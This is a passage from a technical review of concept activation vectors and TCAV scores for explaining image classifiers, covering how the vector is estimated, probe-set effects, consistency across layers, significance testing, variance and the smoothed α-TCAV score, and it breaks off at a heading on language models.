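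High held-out accuracy shows that a weighted sum of the activations can separate the two sets of pictures, but it doesn't guarantee that the separation is based on stripes. The contrasting pictures in this experiment were ordinary ImageNet photographs, so a classifier might have done well partly by distinguishing close-ups of surfaces from whole scenes. Testing on the held-out pictures would not reveal this, because they came from the same two sources.

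Low accuracy is harder to interpret. It may mean that the model has not learned the concept at that layer, as researchers usually conclude, or that the examples are too few or badly chosen, or that the boundary between the groups is curved.

The classifier's accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the concept. Suppose a layer has two numbers, stripes add 1 to both, and the zebra logit is the first number minus the second. A classifier can detect stripes from the sum of the numbers, but adding stripes doesn't change the logit. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) treats the classifier's accuracy as a measure of whether the network encodes the concept, and the logit's sensitivity along the CAV as a measure of whether the prediction depends on it.

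Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch and computed CAVs after every pass through the data. The CAVs' accuracy rose with the model's, and both jumped whenever the training schedule cut the learning rate. They take this as a sign that the model learns to use the concepts. But better features could raise both accuracies even if some of the concepts had no effect on any prediction. Their rankings of concepts by layer are better supported, because they concern only how well a concept can be read from the model. For example, "wave" ranked first in the first block of layers and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout.

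### Ways of estimating the direction

Let t be +1 for a concept picture and −1 for a contrasting one. Let m₊ be the average activation of the concept pictures, m₋ that of the contrasting pictures, and m the average over both sets together.

| Estimator | How it finds v |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine (SVM) | Minimises the average of max(0, 1 − t(v · a + b)), plus a penalty on the size of v |
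| Logistic regression | Minimises the average of log(1 + exp(−t(v · a + b))), plus a similar penalty |
| Difference of means (PatternCAV) | v = m₊ − m₋ |
| FastCAV | v = m₊ − m, scaled to length 1 |

The SVM's boundary depends only on the pictures that lie near it or on the wrong side. Logistic regression uses every picture but gives the most weight to those that are hardest to classify. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, the original TCAV code uses an SVM by default, and the official repository also offers logistic regression.

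The last two estimators involve no search for a boundary. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) derive the difference of means by reversing the classifier's task. PatternCAV predicts each entry of the activation from the label, rather than the label from the activation. With two groups, the best slope for an entry is the difference between the group averages. Wenkmann and Garreau trace the same estimator to work by Martin in 2019.

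FastCAV looks like a different method, but a line of algebra shows that it gives the same direction. With n₊ concept pictures and n₋ contrasting ones,

m₊ − m = n₋ / (n₊ + n₋) × (m₊ − m₋)

The fraction is positive, so scaling the vector to length 1 removes it for any activations and set sizes.

Schmalwasser and colleagues present this vector as a quick substitute for the SVM. It was 46 times faster on average, and on the last layer of ResNet-50 it took 0.3 seconds compared with 13.8 for the SVM. They justify it using Fisher's discriminant, which takes the difference of means and corrects it for how activations vary within each group. The correction changes nothing if that variation is equally large in every direction. The SVM is equivalent to Fisher's discriminant fitted only to the pictures that fix the boundary, and in such large spaces most pictures help fix it. On ResNet-50, 77 per cent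 of the concept pictures and 98 per cent of the random ones did.

Schmalwasser and colleagues admit that these assumptions are strong. The full correction is also hard to estimate from so few pictures. Averaged over the layers of ResNet-50, Fisher's discriminant reached 72 per cent accuracy, against 89 per cent for the plain difference of means. The average cosine similarity between FastCAV and SVM vectors was between 0.81 and 0.90, depending on the model. This corresponds to an angle of 26 to 36 degrees, which is small in a space where two random directions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart. The two methods often gave similar TCAV scores too, for example 0.78 and 0.73 for stripes in pictures of lionfish. But an angle of 30 degrees can change the sign of a weak sensitivity.

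### Separating two groups and following the concept

Pahde and colleagues recommend the same vector for the opposite reason, that it differs from the SVM's. An example with four pictures shows how the two vectors can differ. Suppose stripes add 1 to the first of an activation's two numbers, and brightness adds 2 to both.

| Picture | Activation |
|---|---|
| Striped, dark | (1, 0) |
| Striped, bright | (3, 2) |
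| Plain, dark | (0, 0) |
| Plain, bright | (2, 2) |

Adding stripes to any picture moves it by (1, 0), and the difference of means is also (1, 0). But no threshold on the first number separates the groups, because the bright plain picture scores higher on it than the dark striped one. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels out the brightness and separates the groups perfectly. An SVM therefore returns the direction (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from (1, 0). Its weight on the second number is negative even though stripes don't affect that number.

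Suppose the zebra logit is the second number, so it responds only to brightness. The sensitivity along (1, 0) is correctly zero. The sensitivity along the SVM's vector, scaled to length 1, is −0.71, so an analyst would conclude that stripes count against "zebra".

Haufe and colleagues had described this effect in brain imaging in 2014, and Pahde and colleagues apply it to CAVs. They call anything in the activations that is unrelated to the concept a *distractor*, whether it is noise or another concept. They also work out how far the separating direction turns. Let the concept move activations along (1, 0), let a distractor of random strength, with variance 1, act at an angle τ to the second axis, and let each number have independent noise of variance σ². Of all the directions that respond equally to the concept, the one with the least variance is

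(1, −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ))

A classifier tends towards this direction because less variance means fewer mistakes. For a distractor at 45 degrees and σ² = 0.1, the direction is (1, −0.83), which is 40 degrees off. With σ² = 1, it is (1, −0.33), or 18 degrees off, because more independent noise in the second number makes it less useful for cancelling the distractor.

The scale of the activations also affects the learned direction. Multiplying one entry by ten makes the concept's effect on it ten times as large, but a logistic regression without a penalty then needs only a tenth of the weight on that entry to make the same predictions. If the concept direction and the weight vector were both (1, 1) before the change, they would become (10, 1) and (0.1, 1), which are 79 degrees apart. Rescaling all entries to a common range helps, but Pahde and colleagues note that analysts commonly skip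 this step.

The difference of means cancels brightness only if the two sets have the same average brightness. Without the dark striped picture, the difference becomes (2, 1), so the vector contains brightness as well as stripes.

To measure these errors in real networks, Pahde and colleagues used images in which they could add or remove a concept. They put timestamps on 1 per cent of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, and brightened a fifth of the hand X-rays in one age group. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part such as a wing or beak. For each image, they took the true direction to be the activation with the concept minus the activation without it. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the SVM's vector was, although the SVM separated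 the groups better. This test favours the difference of means, because the true direction is also computed by subtracting activations. It is still a reasonable test for TCAV, which is meant to measure what happens when an activation moves the way the concept would move it.

In a further experiment that did not depend on that measure, Pahde and colleagues retrained networks with a penalty on sensitivity along the CAV, to stop them relying on the timestamps. They then tested the networks on skin images that all carried a timestamp. ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 54 to 73 per cent with the difference of means and to 59 per cent with the SVM. However, with the difference of means, its accuracy on images without timestamps fell from 84 to 76 per cent. On the X-rays, the same network did better with the SVM (73 per cent against 67), and for real sticking plasters in the skin photographs the choice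 made no difference. The evidence favours the difference of means overall, but not on every task. Pahde and colleagues prefer a classifier's weights for deciding whether a concept is present in a picture.

### Choosing the examples

All these estimators depend on the probe set. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that different probe sets produced very different explanations, which suggests that an explanation may not hold beyond the pictures used to make it. Wenkmann and Garreau add that two vectors computed for the same concept from different probe sets can have a low cosine similarity.

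Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the concepts in a probe set are often harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. If stripes are harder for a model to learn than zebras, the model probably doesn't use stripes to identify zebras, so they recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn. In their studies with people, explanations became much less useful beyond 32 concepts, whereas existing methods use hundreds or thousands.

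The contrasting pictures affect the vector as much as the concept pictures do. With random photographs, the vector points from the average photograph towards striped things, and includes whatever else striped things have in common. For finer distinctions, Kim and colleagues suggest *relative CAVs*, which replace the random photographs with examples of a related concept, such as dotted textures, or dotted and meshed ones together. Whatever all the textures share then largely cancels out, but the result has a narrower meaning. If the contrast is dotted textures, a positive sensitivity means that the logit rises as the activation becomes more striped and less dotted, and either change could be responsible.

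### The same concept at different layers

A CAV belongs to a single layer, and an analyst may get different answers from different layers. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, examine this along with two other properties of CAVs. Let f be the part of the network that turns the activation a₁ at an earlier layer into the activation a₂ at a later one. Two concept vectors v₁ and v₂ are *consistent* if, for every input,

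f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

A step along v₁ at the earlier layer must then have exactly the same effect as a step along v₂ at the later one. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this is possible only if f is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with period v₁. Real networks are very unlikely to have that form. Many contain ReLU, a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises ReLU's output from 2 to 3, but adding 1 to −3 leaves the output at zero, so no single v₂ can match both changes.

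They also found that the mismatch for "striped" in ResNet-50 was smaller than for random vectors, but did not reach zero even when they adjusted v₂ to minimize it. They suggest that CAVs at different layers represent different parts of a concept.

The mismatch can affect TCAV scores. In ResNet-50, stripes could be detected with over 96 per cent accuracy at every layer they tested. At one late layer the scores indicated that stripes favour "tiger" and "leopard", but earlier layers showed no such effect. To measure how common this is, they counted how many layers scored above and below the average for random vectors, and converted the counts into a number from 0 (an even split) to 1 (all layers agree). The mean was 0.87 for 6 ImageNet classes and 16 concepts. Only 2 per cent of the cases were evenly split, but 14 per cent scored 0.5 or less, which with four layers means that at least one disagreed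 with the rest. The layers therefore usually agree on the direction of the effect, although exact consistency is practically impossible, and an analyst who tests only one layer cannot tell whether the others agree with it.

### Concepts that come mixed together

A vector labelled "red" may also carry information about shape. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV for one concept *entangled* with a second concept if every example that contains the second concept scores higher along the vector than every example that lacks it. Real activations rarely separate this cleanly, so in practice Nicolson and colleagues compare the cosine similarities between CAVs.

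To study this, they built Elements, a set of computer-generated images in which they control every association. Each image contains four objects that vary in colour, shape, texture and other properties, and the classes are combinations such as "striped squares". A network must represent the concepts to reach high accuracy on all of these classes, so the researchers know which concepts each class depends on.

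Three networks were trained, each on a different version of the data. When all combinations were equally common, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When only triangles could be red, the two CAVs were slightly similar. When red and triangle always occurred together, they were nearly as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. CAVs for concepts that exclude each other often had negative similarities, so a CAV for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

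In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although the class does not depend on colour. Nicolson and colleagues consider the score misleading. They think the network is unlikely to use colour because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle. But this accuracy shows only that the network does not need red. Because every red object was a triangle, the network could still treat red as extra evidence without making mistakes. Recolouring a blue triangle red and checking whether the logit changes would test more directly whether the network uses colour.

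### Position in the image

An unrolled activation has a separate entry for each channel at every position, so at the end of ResNet-50 the classifier can give one channel 49 different weights. If the stripes in the probe set are always on the left, the largest weights will be there, and the CAV will represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues call a vector *spatially dependent* if pictures with the concept in one place all score higher along it than pictures with the concept in another place.

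One can see how a concept's location affects the vector by reshaping the vector into its original grid and calculating the length of the part at each position. When Nicolson and colleagues used concept examples from all over the image, the average lengths were about the same across positions. When they confined the concept to one side, the lengths were large on that side and near zero on the other. They found a similar effect with ImageNet by greying out the middle or the edges of striped pictures.

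A concept vector's dependence on location is useful if the analyst controls it. For a network trained to recognise "striped triangles on the left", a vector for stripes on the left gave high TCAV scores, while a vector for stripes on the right often gave scores no different from those of random vectors. This shows that the network treats stripes differently depending on where they are, which a single vector for "striped" could hide.

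### A test on skin lesions

Nicolson and colleagues then applied their checks to a medical problem earlier researchers had studied with CAVs. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma in the ISIC2019 photographs. For the probe sets, they used a separate collection in which experts had labelled 12 clinical features, such as regular or irregular blood vessels. They added labels for three things that should not affect a diagnosis: dark corners, dark borders and rulers. Each concept had 70 pictures.

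When trained to tell a clinical feature from random lesion pictures, the classifiers were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate, where guessing gives 50. Accuracy rose to 60–75 per cent when the contrasting pictures were ones the experts had marked as lacking the feature. The classifiers for rulers, dark corners and dark borders were 80 to 90 per cent accurate.

The TCAV scores for the clinical features nevertheless looked convincing. Many were consistent across layers, and irregular features counted towards melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. The scores also looked much the same whichever kind of contrasting picture was used, even though some of the classifiers were barely better than guessing.

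The cosine similarities cast doubt on this result. Regular and irregular blood vessels are opposites, so their vectors should point in different directions. But when the contrasting pictures were those without the feature, the vector for regular vessels was closest to the one for irregular vessels, with a similarity of 0.11. Its similarities to all the others were zero or negative. Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to the two concepts sharing contrasting pictures. Suppose the first number of an activation records whether vessels are visible and the second how regular they are, with averages of (0, 0) for lesions without vessels, (1, 0.5) for regular vessels and (1, −0.5) for irregular ones. Measured from (0, 0), both vectors mostly represent whether vessels are visible, and their similarity is 0.6. A relative CAV from irregular to regular vessels would be (0, 1), which represents only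 regularity.

They concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could support meaningful scores. The vectors for rulers, dark corners and dark borders were better, but questions remained. Most of the dark-border vector's magnitude was at the top of the image, so they flipped the probe images at random to remove any positional bias. Accuracy improved, but the vector stayed lopsided. For rulers, one layer indicated a positive effect on the melanoma prediction and a later layer indicated a negative one, although accuracy at the two layers differed by less than one percentage point. There was weak evidence that the model responds to dark corners.

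Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs at several layers, checking that related and opposite concepts have the expected similarities, and mapping each vector's length across the image. They also warn that a concept with a high TCAV score may be entangled with others. These checks take little effort, and in this case they overturned a result that looked medically sensible. They can reveal a bad vector, but passing them doesn't prove that a vector is good, because the analyst can only compare it with related concepts she has thought of.

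### Concepts without a single direction

Some concepts may not correspond to any one direction. Suppose a layer represents brightness as a single number, and the concept is "badly exposed". Underexposed photographs lie at −2, overexposed ones at 2, and well-exposed ones around 0. The badly exposed and well-exposed groups have the same average, so the difference of means is zero. No single threshold separates the two groups either.

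Wenkmann and Garreau describe two methods for such cases. Concept Activation Regions, which Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed in 2022, uses a kernel SVM, which can draw a curved boundary because it compares a new activation with the training examples instead of weighting its entries. The concept is a region, or here two separate ones. Concept Gradient, by Bai and colleagues, describes the concept with a nonlinear function of the activation. The function's gradient gives a direction at each point. Here, exposure worsens toward higher numbers for a photograph at 1 and toward lower numbers for one at −1.

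This flexibility makes the classifier's accuracy harder to interpret. A sufficiently powerful classifier could find stripes in the raw pixels, so its success at a later layer would not show that the earlier layers had helped extract them. But the layers that follow are also nonlinear and may use a concept that no flat boundary can isolate. A curved boundary depends on the probe set just as a flat one does. If all the badly exposed photographs came from one camera, the region could correspond to the camera instead of the exposure.

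## From a concept direction to a TCAV score

A concept activation vector describes how one layer represents a concept, such as stripes, even if later layers don't respond to that direction. To measure their response, the analyst takes the dot product of the vector and the gradient of a class logit with respect to that layer's activations.

### Sensitivity for one picture

Let a be a picture's activation at the chosen layer, v the CAV scaled to length 1, and h the rest of the network, which turns the activation into the zebra logit. Kim and colleagues define the conceptual sensitivity of the class to the concept as

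S = lim(ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

The software runs the picture through the network and stores a, then works back from the logit to get the gradient ∇h(a). The dot stands for the multiplication that gave 0.4 in the earlier two-number example. The gradient does not depend on the concept, so each further concept needs only one more such multiplication.

This calculation changes the activations, not the photograph, and there may be no possible photograph that produces the activation a + εv. S is also a rate of change for a vanishingly small step, so it does not measure how much the logit would change if the photographed object were covered in stripes.

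The size of S, like the distance between two activations, depends on the scale of the layer. Doubling the activations and halving the weights that follow halves the gradient, and so halves S. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), a study of models that grade second-language speaking, corrects for this by multiplying the direction by the average length of the layer's activations. That length doubles when the gradient halves, so S stays the same and its size can be compared across layers and models.

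### From sensitivities to a score

The TCAV score is the fraction of a class's inputs for which S is positive. Kim and colleagues count every picture with the class label, including any the model misclassifies. The table gives made-up sensitivities to stripes for five zebra photographs in two models.

| Model | Sensitivities | TCAV score | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.016 |
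| B | 4, 5, 3, −0.01, −0.02 | 0.6 | 2.394 |

Model A gets the highest possible score although its logit hardly responds to stripes. In model B, stripes strongly affect the logit for three photographs, but two negligible negative sensitivities lower the score to 0.6. The average sensitivity is about 150 times larger in B, yet an analyst who ranked the models by TCAV score would conclude that stripes matter more in A.

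One extreme photograph can dominate the average sensitivity, and the size of the average changes with the scale of the layer. The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so doubling the layer's activations does not change it. An analyst can avoid most misunderstandings by reporting both the average and the TCAV score, or by plotting all the sensitivities.

### What 0, 0.5 and 1 mean

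A score of 1 means that a small step along the CAV raises the logit for every picture in the class. It does not mean that the concept is necessary for the prediction or more important than other concepts. Several concepts can all score 1 for the same class, because TCAV scores, unlike additive attributions, need not add up to a fixed total.

In *E-TCAV* (2026), the concept "necktie" had a TCAV score close to 1 for the class "not blond" in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. *E-TCAV* infers that the model would lower its score for that class if a picture had no necktie. The high TCAV score does not establish this, because the sensitivity measures the effect of a tiny step and removing a necktie is a large change. The necktie vector may also be entangled with gender, because most people who wear neckties are men.

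A score of 0 means that no picture in the class has a positive sensitivity, usually because the concept lowers the logit for all of them. But Schnoor and colleagues point out that sensitivities of exactly zero count the same as negative ones, so a concept that the later layers ignore also scores 0.

A score of 0.5 could mean that the concept makes no consistent difference, or that it has strong effects in opposite directions. For example, grass might raise the zebra logit in photographs of the whole animal and lower it in close-ups. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports TCAV scores for the concept "dog" on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Most classes for which dogs should be irrelevant scored close to 0.5. The scores also depended heavily on the layer.

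At the end of ResNet-50, a single CAV can only produce a score of 0 or 1. The network averages the last activation over all positions and takes a weighted sum, so the logit is a linear function of that activation and its gradient is the same for every picture. All zebra photographs therefore have the same sensitivity to a given CAV. If the scores of ten CAVs at this layer average 0.8, eight of the ten had a positive sensitivity, which does not mean that stripes help in 80 per cent of the photographs.

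### Testing a score against chance

Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV and therefore a score. Kim and colleagues therefore compute the CAV many times, typically 500, each time with a different batch of random photographs. A meaningful concept should give consistent scores across these runs. They check this with a two-sided t-test, which divides the difference between the average score and 0.5 by the standard error of the average. If the result is too far from zero to be likely by chance, they treat the concept as related to the class.

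With 500 runs, even a very small difference from 0.5 will pass the test. Suppose the scores average 0.52 and have a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045, so the average lies 4.5 standard errors above 0.5, which would happen by chance less than once in ten thousand tests. With ten runs and the same average and standard deviation, the average lies only 0.6 standard errors above 0.5, and the difference isn't significant. Passing the test shows that the average probably isn't exactly 0.5, but gives little information about how far from 0.5 it is.

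Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They use two, so the usual threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025. Many studies test far more combinations of concepts and classes. With 16 concepts and 6 classes there are 96 tests, and about two would pass at 0.025 even if none of the concepts had any effect. Correcting for all 96 would require a threshold of about 0.0005.

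A more serious weakness is that all 500 runs use the same concept pictures and change only the random photographs. Suppose the "concept" is thirty photographs picked at random and kept for every run. Their average activation will differ a little from that of photographs in general, by the same amount each time. If this difference raises the zebra logit by as much as the typical variation between random batches, a picture's sensitivity will be positive in about 84 per cent of the runs. The meaningless set would then very probably be significant in a t-test over 500 runs, although Kim and colleagues introduced the test to guard against meaningless CAVs.

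Later researchers often compare the scores with those of random vectors instead of with 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues compute CAVs from sets of random images and use their average TCAV score as the null score for each layer. When both random sets are the same size and come from the same pool, swapping them reverses the vector and changes a score of, say, 0.7 to 0.3. The random scores should therefore average 0.5 in the long run, unless some sensitivities are exactly zero. The comparison mainly adds the spread of the random scores. At the end of ResNet-50, for instance, half of all random vectors score 1, so a single score of 1 for stripes does not show that the concept matters there. To rule out the meaningless set of thirty photographs, the analyst would have to treat each random set like the concept, keeping it fixed, running it against many batches and averaging the scores, and then check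 how often a random set scores as high as stripes.

*Scalable and Explainable Learner-Video Interaction Prediction using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) computes its score by counting the inputs for which the model is more sensitive to the concept than to a random one, and repeats the calculation 25 times with different divisions of the data. If the model's sensitivity for an input is 0.3 to the concept and 0.5 to the random concept, that input counts towards an ordinary TCAV score but not towards this one.

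### The case studies of 2018

Kim and colleagues first applied TCAV to two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. For the zebra class, they compared striped, dotted and zigzagged textures. "Dotted" got a high score at one layer of GoogLeNet, but its CAVs at that layer failed the significance test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept.

For the class "dumbbell", the concept "arms" had a higher TCAV score than the other concepts. Earlier researchers had generated pictures that strongly activate the network's dumbbell detector, and these pictures showed an arm holding the dumbbell. TCAV provided a quantitative measure of this association. The concept "female" also had a high score for the class "apron", although gender was not among the labels that the network had learned.

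In the third study, a model graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (none) to 4 (the most severe). At level 4, the signs that doctors use for that grade had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. At level 1, aneurysms scored fairly high, although they are typical of level 2. This fits the model's errors, since it often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight at level 1.

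These results made the method popular, but they are weak evidence that it is accurate. In most of them, the score matched what people already believed about the class, and a vector that mixed stripes with something else common in zebra pictures could have matched those beliefs too. The retina study is more informative because the unexpected score matched a mistake the model made. However, nobody tested whether changing the model's use of aneurysms would remove the mistake.

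### How much the vector and the score vary

The random photographs in the probe set differ from run to run, so the CAV and the score differ too. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that an analyst may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They studied how this variation changes with the number N of random photographs per run, with the concept pictures kept the same.

When the vector is a difference of means, the average of the concept pictures is fixed, so the vector's variance comes only from the average of the random pictures. That variance falls in proportion to 1/N, like that of any average. Wenkmann and Garreau proved the same rate for the other usual estimators, including logistic regression. Their proof for logistic regression assumes that the random pictures surround the average concept picture in every direction and that the vector converges to a limit as N grows. At this rate,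 ten times as many random pictures reduce the vector's variance, summed over its entries, to about a tenth. The sensitivity is a weighted sum of those entries, so its variance falls at the same rate.

The variance of the TCAV score can stop falling as random photographs are added, because the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. Suppose a zebra photograph's true sensitivity, the value it would have with unlimited data, is 0.05, and noise in the CAV adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The measured sensitivity is then positive 69 per cent of the time. With a hundred times as many random photographs, the standard deviation falls to 0.01 and the measured sensitivity is almost always positive. But if the true sensitivity is zero, the measured one is equally likely to be positive or negative, however small the error becomes. Wenkmann and Garreau call such inputs *borderline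 points*.

The directional derivatives of borderline photographs can also change sign together, because all the photographs share one CAV. For example, a class of 100 photographs might have 60 with clearly positive derivatives, 20 with clearly negative ones and 20 with derivatives near zero. If those last 20 have similar gradients, the score jumps between 0.6 and 0.8 from run to run. If their signs changed independently, the score would usually stay within a few hundredths of 0.7.

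Wenkmann and Garreau tested these predictions with 10 to 300 random examples per run and 50 CAVs at each size, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. They used four kinds of data:

- images, mainly with ResNet-50 and the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted";
- a table of people's incomes, with "male" and "female" as concepts;
- film reviews, with sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives as concepts;
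- images combined with text, using the models CLIP and LLaVA-1.5.

They conclude that the variance of CAVs falls roughly as 1/N in all four, and the variance of scores stays about the same in most settings. The curves they fitted to their results vary more than this. An exact 1/N law would reduce the variance by a factor of 30 between 10 and 300 examples. The table gives the reductions the curves imply for one layer of ResNet-50.

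| Estimator | Reduction in CAV variance | Reduction in score variance | Standard deviation of the score at N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 21-fold | 10-fold | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 7-fold | 4-fold | 0.04 |
| SVM | 1.6-fold | 1.5-fold | 0.06 |

Wenkmann and Garreau note that the difference of means comes closest to the predicted rate. The SVM hardly improves, perhaps because its training is partly random. The scores for images become fairly stable with all three methods, but on the income data the SVM scores still have a standard deviation of 0.24 to 0.32 at 300 examples, so a single run is very unreliable.

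To get a stable vector, for example to steer a model by adding it to the model's activations, Schnoor and colleagues recommend the difference of means with as many random examples as possible. To get a stable score, they recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores, which they call *Multi-TCAV*. The variance of the average is proportional to 1/s, where s is the number of independent runs.

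None of these figures include the uncertainty that comes from the choice of concept pictures. For the difference of means, Schnoor and colleagues show that each set of pictures contributes its variance divided by its size. With 50 concept pictures and 50 random ones that vary equally, the total is proportional to 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04. Raising the number of random pictures to 5,000 reduces this only to 0.0202. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty then comes from the 50 concept pictures, and the analyst can measure it only by drawing different concept pictures for different runs instead of reusing the same 50.

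*Concept activation vectors* (2025) describes how someone could manipulate a TCAV score by choosing contrasting pictures that push it towards 0 or 1.

### α-TCAV: a vote that can be uncertain

A TCAV score is an average of votes, in which each picture votes 1 if its sensitivity is positive and 0 if it is not. Schnoor and colleagues trace the instability to the sudden jump between 0 and 1. Their method, α-TCAV, replaces the vote with

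Φ(αS)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It rises smoothly from 0 to 1, with Φ(−1) = 0.16, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ(2) = 0.98. The number α sets how steep the rise is. A very large α brings back the ordinary TCAV score, while an α close to zero gives every picture a vote of about 0.5.

With α = 1, the scores for the five zebra photographs change from 1.0 to 0.51 in model A and from 0.6 to 0.80 in model B, which reverses the order of the two models. But α = 1 is arbitrary, and activations on a different scale would need a different value. Schnoor and colleagues therefore derive α from the noise in the CAV.

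They assume that the measured sensitivity of a picture follows a normal distribution around its true value. Let τ be the standard deviation when the analyst uses all the examples for one CAV. They single out two values of α:

- α† = 1/τ makes the vote equal to the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the measured one and no prior knowledge about it.
- α* = 1/(τ√(s − 1)) gives the same average as Multi-TCAV with s runs that share the same examples.

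In the earlier example, the gradient was (2, −1) and the sensitivity was 0.4. Suppose the errors in the CAV's two entries are independent, with variances of 0.01 and 0.04. The variance of the sensitivity is then 2² × 0.01 + 1² × 0.04 = 0.08, so τ is 0.28 and the sensitivity is 1.41 times the noise. An ordinary vote would be 1, but the vote is 0.92 with α† and, for s = 5, 0.76 with α*.

Pictures in the same class have different gradients and therefore different values of τ, so Schnoor and colleagues calculate τ separately for each picture. The CAV has 100,352 entries, so the full covariance matrix of its errors would have about ten billion. When the CAV is a difference of means, the analyst can calculate τ² without that matrix. The analyst takes the dot product of the picture's gradient with the activation of every picture in the probe set, computes the variance of these products within each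 of the two groups, divides each variance by the size of its group, and adds the results.

The calibrated choice, α†, corrects for noise but not for small effects. If the sensitivities in model A were measured with an error of only 0.001, each would be at least ten times the noise, every vote would be practically 1, and the score would be 1.0 again. Schnoor and colleagues say that their score accounts for the magnitude of the sensitivity, but with α† only the magnitude relative to the noise counts. An analyst who wants to know how strongly the logit responds still has to look at the sensitivities themselves.

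α* reduces the variance compared with Multi-TCAV by about a third when the true sensitivity is zero. For s = 5, the variance of one picture's score falls from 0.05 to 0.032. The reduction is exactly one third for s = 2 and approaches 36 per cent as s grows. It is larger for sensitivities further from zero. With many runs, it reaches about 56 per cent when the true sensitivity equals the noise in a single run. Schnoor and colleagues prove that the variance is never larger than Multi-TCAV's. The proof extends to the score of a whole class, provided that the errors are normally distributed and the analyst knows their true variances. With estimated variances, the guarantee need not hold exactly.

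The reduction occurs because Multi-TCAV depends on which examples happen to land in which run. Given the combined CAV, the α* score equals the average over all the results that different runs could have produced. The analyst therefore gets the benefit of averaging without training the separate vectors.

α† is less stable. For a picture whose true sensitivity is zero, its vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 0.083. That is a third of the ordinary vote's 0.25 but more than the 0.05 of Multi-TCAV with five runs.

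### The tests on birds

Schnoor and colleagues tested the scores on CUB-200-2011, a set of bird photographs labelled with species and with attributes such as colours. They trained a small nonlinear classifier on the activations of a fixed ResNet-18, three times with different random starting points. They computed scores for ten attributes and ten species, using 40, 160 or 400 examples for the CAV and drawing new examples 250 times for each setting. Multi-TCAV used five runs.

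Ordinary TCAV varied the most and α* the least. The averages of α* and Multi-TCAV were nearly equal, as the theory predicts. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the attributes, so it adds little for someone who only wants to know which of several clearly different concepts ranks first. The variance of the class scores fell as the number of examples N grew, but more slowly than 1/N.

The reference for judging accuracy was the sign of each picture's sensitivity under a CAV computed with many more examples. There were two versions of this CAV. One contrasted all birds that have an attribute with all birds that lack it. The other contrasted them within each species and then averaged over species. The two versions can differ considerably, because when an attribute is common in a few species, the first also encodes what those species look like.

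The α† score predicted the signs of the first reference best, whereas α* usually did better with the second. For some of the smoothed scores, the error against the second reference grew slightly as the number of examples rose, because more examples gave a more precise estimate of the direction that mixed the attribute with the species. The experiment therefore shows that α-TCAV makes scores more reproducible, but not that they are faithful. Both references are themselves CAVs, so agreeing with them doesn't prove that the network uses the attribute.

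### One vector or several

For an analyst with a fixed number of examples, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing them among several CAVs and averaging the scores, whereas Schnoor and colleagues recommend using them all for one CAV with smooth votes.

They object to dividing the examples because each CAV becomes noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. Suppose a picture's true sensitivity to the concept is positive and twice the noise of a CAV made from all the examples. That CAV gives the right sign 98 per cent of the time. Five CAVs, each made from a fifth of the examples, give the right sign only 81 per cent of the time, so the picture's expected average score is 0.81 despite its clear sensitivity. The expected score also depends on the number of examples per run, so two laboratories using 50 and 500 would get different averages for the same model and concept.

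α* has the same bias, since it is designed to match the Multi-TCAV average. Its advantages over Multi-TCAV are lower variance and fewer CAVs to compute. To reduce the bias as well, the analyst must choose a larger α, such as α†, and accept more variation for pictures near zero.

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. Wenkmann and Garreau compare several CAVs with a single CAV that uses ordinary votes. For that comparison, their advice is sound whenever many pictures are borderline. They didn't test smooth votes. Their advice also fits the common case in which random photographs cost almost nothing. An analyst with an unlimited supply can use as many as she likes in each run, so, leaving aside the error due to the concept pictures, adding runs need not make each run noisier.

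For the difference of means, one CAV with smooth votes seems the better choice, because its noise is easy to calculate and its variance is provably no higher than with several runs. Experimental evidence is still limited to simulations and one set of bird photographs. With an SVM, the analyst would probably have to fit many vectors anyway to estimate the noise, so using one CAV would save little work, and averaging over runs remains a reasonable option.

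### Scores for language models

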